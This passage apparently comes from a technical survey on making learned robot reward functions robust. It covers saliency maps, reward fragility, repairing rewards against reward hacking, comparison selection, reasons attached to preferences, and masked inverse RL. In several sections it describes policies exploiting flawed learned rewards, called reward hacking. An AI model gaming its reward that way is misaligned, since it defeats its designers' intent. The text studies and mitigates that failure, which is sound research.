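A *saliency map* shows how steeply the reward rises or falls as each input increases, at each moment of a trajectory. Backpropagation computes these slopes. For the feeding network, the slope for the signed difference stayed positive throughout, although it should turn negative once the spoon passes the mouth. An engineer could spot this error in the map before the robot feeds anyone.

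However, the map describes only the trajectory it comes from. A positive slope is correct when the spoon is in front of the face. Tien and colleagues found the fault by using a trajectory from the failed policy, so they had to retrain first. Without that trajectory, they would have had to think of testing the region behind the head. With camera images, it is also much harder to say what slope each pixel should have.

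A false cue does not always cause bad behaviour. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, used saliency maps to show that a network had learned something quite different from the true reward, yet policies trained on this learned reward earned almost the same returns in two grid worlds. The same approach exposed a learned reward that would send the agent to an object that destroys the goal. Inspection can therefore find a false cue, but the engineer still has to work out where that cue would make the robot behave badly.

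### Rewards that fail a fresh policy

Most methods that learn from comparisons train a policy and a reward together, and researchers usually report how well that policy does. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) instead froze the reward, trained a new policy from scratch with the same algorithm, and found that the new policy could fail. Guided Cost Learning had shown the same kind of failure in a pouring task, with rewards learned from demonstrations.

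In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million steps in total to 8 million, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original policy ran better, but new policies trained on the finished reward ran worse. They suggest that a well-trained policy produces mostly good clips, so the comparisons contain little information about how to get from bad behaviour to good. A new policy starts with random movements, where the reward is least reliable. They did not see this effect in small grid worlds, so it may not be general.

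One of those grid worlds had two rooms joined by a doorway, with a reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies seldom visited the outer room, and single networks sometimes gave high rewards to places there. New policies did much worse than the original almost as often as they did much better, and some earned almost nothing. With the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduced the falsely high rewards because the networks made different errors in the outer room. It would not remove an error they all shared, such as a preference for a high signed difference.

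The ensemble had almost no effect on the original policies. Anyone who judged the rewards by those policies alone would have missed both the problem and the benefit.

### Fresh labels where the new policy goes

If the failures come from states without data, the engineer can ask people about those states. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a reward that a person has written by hand and let a network g learn a correction:

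r(s, a, s′) = r_hand(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and collects comparisons between that policy's trajectories and a reference policy's, which may be mediocre. If the new policy exploits the reward, the comparisons show it. The loss discourages corrections where the hand-written reward already ranked a pair correctly. Where the ranking was wrong, the loss favours lowering the return of the worse trajectory over raising that of the better one, which targets scores that are too high.

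This method matched or beat every alternative on a set of tasks known for exploitable rewards, and it needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The comparisons were simulated, and the method needs a hand-written reward that is worth correcting.

Fresh labels alone are not enough. Tien and colleagues also tried adding them, over 50 rounds. In each round, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with all the earlier ones, and continued training both the reward and the policy. Accuracy remained high, but the robots still failed. Each round added hundreds of comparisons or more, so a shortage of labels is unlikely to explain the failure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues may owe much of their success to the hand-written starting point and the emphasis on lowering scores.

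### Choosing comparisons from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the engineer has only recorded trajectories and can ask a limited number of questions about them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) presents six small grid tasks with deliberate false cues for this setting. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good trajectories end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a network may learn to reward still water, which the agent can get by stopping anywhere.

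The method, IMPEC, chooses the trajectory whose rank it estimates would most reduce the network's uncertainty. A person then compares that trajectory with others until it can be placed in a single ranking of all those chosen so far. Its position implies how it compares with every other trajectory in the ranking, so a few answers provide many labels.

In the water task with lava on the floor, IMPEC raised the average return over five runs from 8.7 with ordinary comparisons to 17.7, and reduced the standard deviation from 12.8 to 2.0. Ordinary training sometimes learned the false cue instead of the goal, and IMPEC did so less often. The gains were smaller in other tasks and negligible in one where every method did poorly. With five runs per task, the statistical evidence is weak. The tests also used little noise, although one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and so produce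 many wrong labels.

### Asking people for their reasons

A comparison does not show why someone preferred a trajectory. If the robot always picks up a large red box in the preferred trajectory and a small blue box in the other, the preference could be about size or colour. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger".

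A pretrained language model turns the reason into a list of numbers, ψ, and the reward network turns the trajectory into a list of the same length, φ. The program then splits φ into a part that points in the direction of ψ and a remainder:

φ_reason = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss only to the reward from the first part. The stricter of two versions also pushes the reward from the remainder to be equal for both trajectories, so that colour cannot explain the preference.

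The main test had four tasks in which a simulated robot was meant to handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows accuracy on new comparisons for networks that received camera images.

| Task | One network per task, usual colours | One network per task, swapped | Shared network, swapped | Shared network with reasons, swapped |
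|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up | 83% | 17% | 53% | 96% |
| Pushing | 100% | 61% | 87% | 100% |
| Placing | 98% | 46% | 83% | 100% |
| Pulling | 100% | 5% | 59% | 98% |

A network with perfect accuracy on the usual colours was right only 5% of the time after the swap. Training one network on all four tasks helped, because no single colour was right in all of them, and reasons accounted for much of the remaining improvement. When the networks received positions and other measurements instead of images, reasons helped less, and for pulling they lowered accuracy from 91% to 86%.

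People may not need to explain every choice. In a two-task version without images, a network given reasons for a quarter of the pairs had 78% accuracy on picking up after the swap, compared with 54% for a single-task network given no reasons. Policies trained on the rewards learned with reasons also generally succeeded more often, but they learned from recorded runs, which give a policy less chance to find new errors than free practice does. All the tests were simulated, and a program wrote the reasons. People may give vague reasons or not know why they preferred something.

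### Saying which inputs matter

Language can also accompany demonstrations. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, taught a robot arm to hand over a coffee mug near a table, a laptop and a person. The state has 19 numbers, and an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" makes most of them irrelevant. A language model reads the instruction and marks each number j with mⱼ = 1 if it matters and 0 if it does not. Training adds a penalty to the maximum-entropy loss:

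L_mask = Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) × |r(s with number j changed at random) − r(s)|

The network thus learns to ignore the irrelevant numbers but still receives them. Setting them to zero instead worked when the marks were perfect, but did badly with the language model's marks, because one mistake removed information the network needed.

If the instruction is only "stay away", a language model first compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the person was avoiding. It found the right meaning 76% of the time. The marks based on these clarified instructions included 88% of the relevant numbers, compared with 100% for clear instructions.

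In simulation, a network that received the instruction without the penalty needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. For a test on a real arm, two experts gave 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. Trajectories chosen using the learned reward lost 45% less true return with the language model's marks than with the instruction alone, and 59% less with perfect marks.

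In that test, the program chose the best of a fixed set of recorded trajectories, so the robot could not search for behaviour outside them. The result is good evidence that the reward ignores irrelevant inputs, but it does not show that the reward would remain reliable under the kind of optimisation in which Tien and colleagues' networks failed. Masks might not have helped the feeding robot either, because the spoon's position relative to the mouth matters. A correct mask would have kept that input, and the network could still have learned the signed difference instead of the distance.
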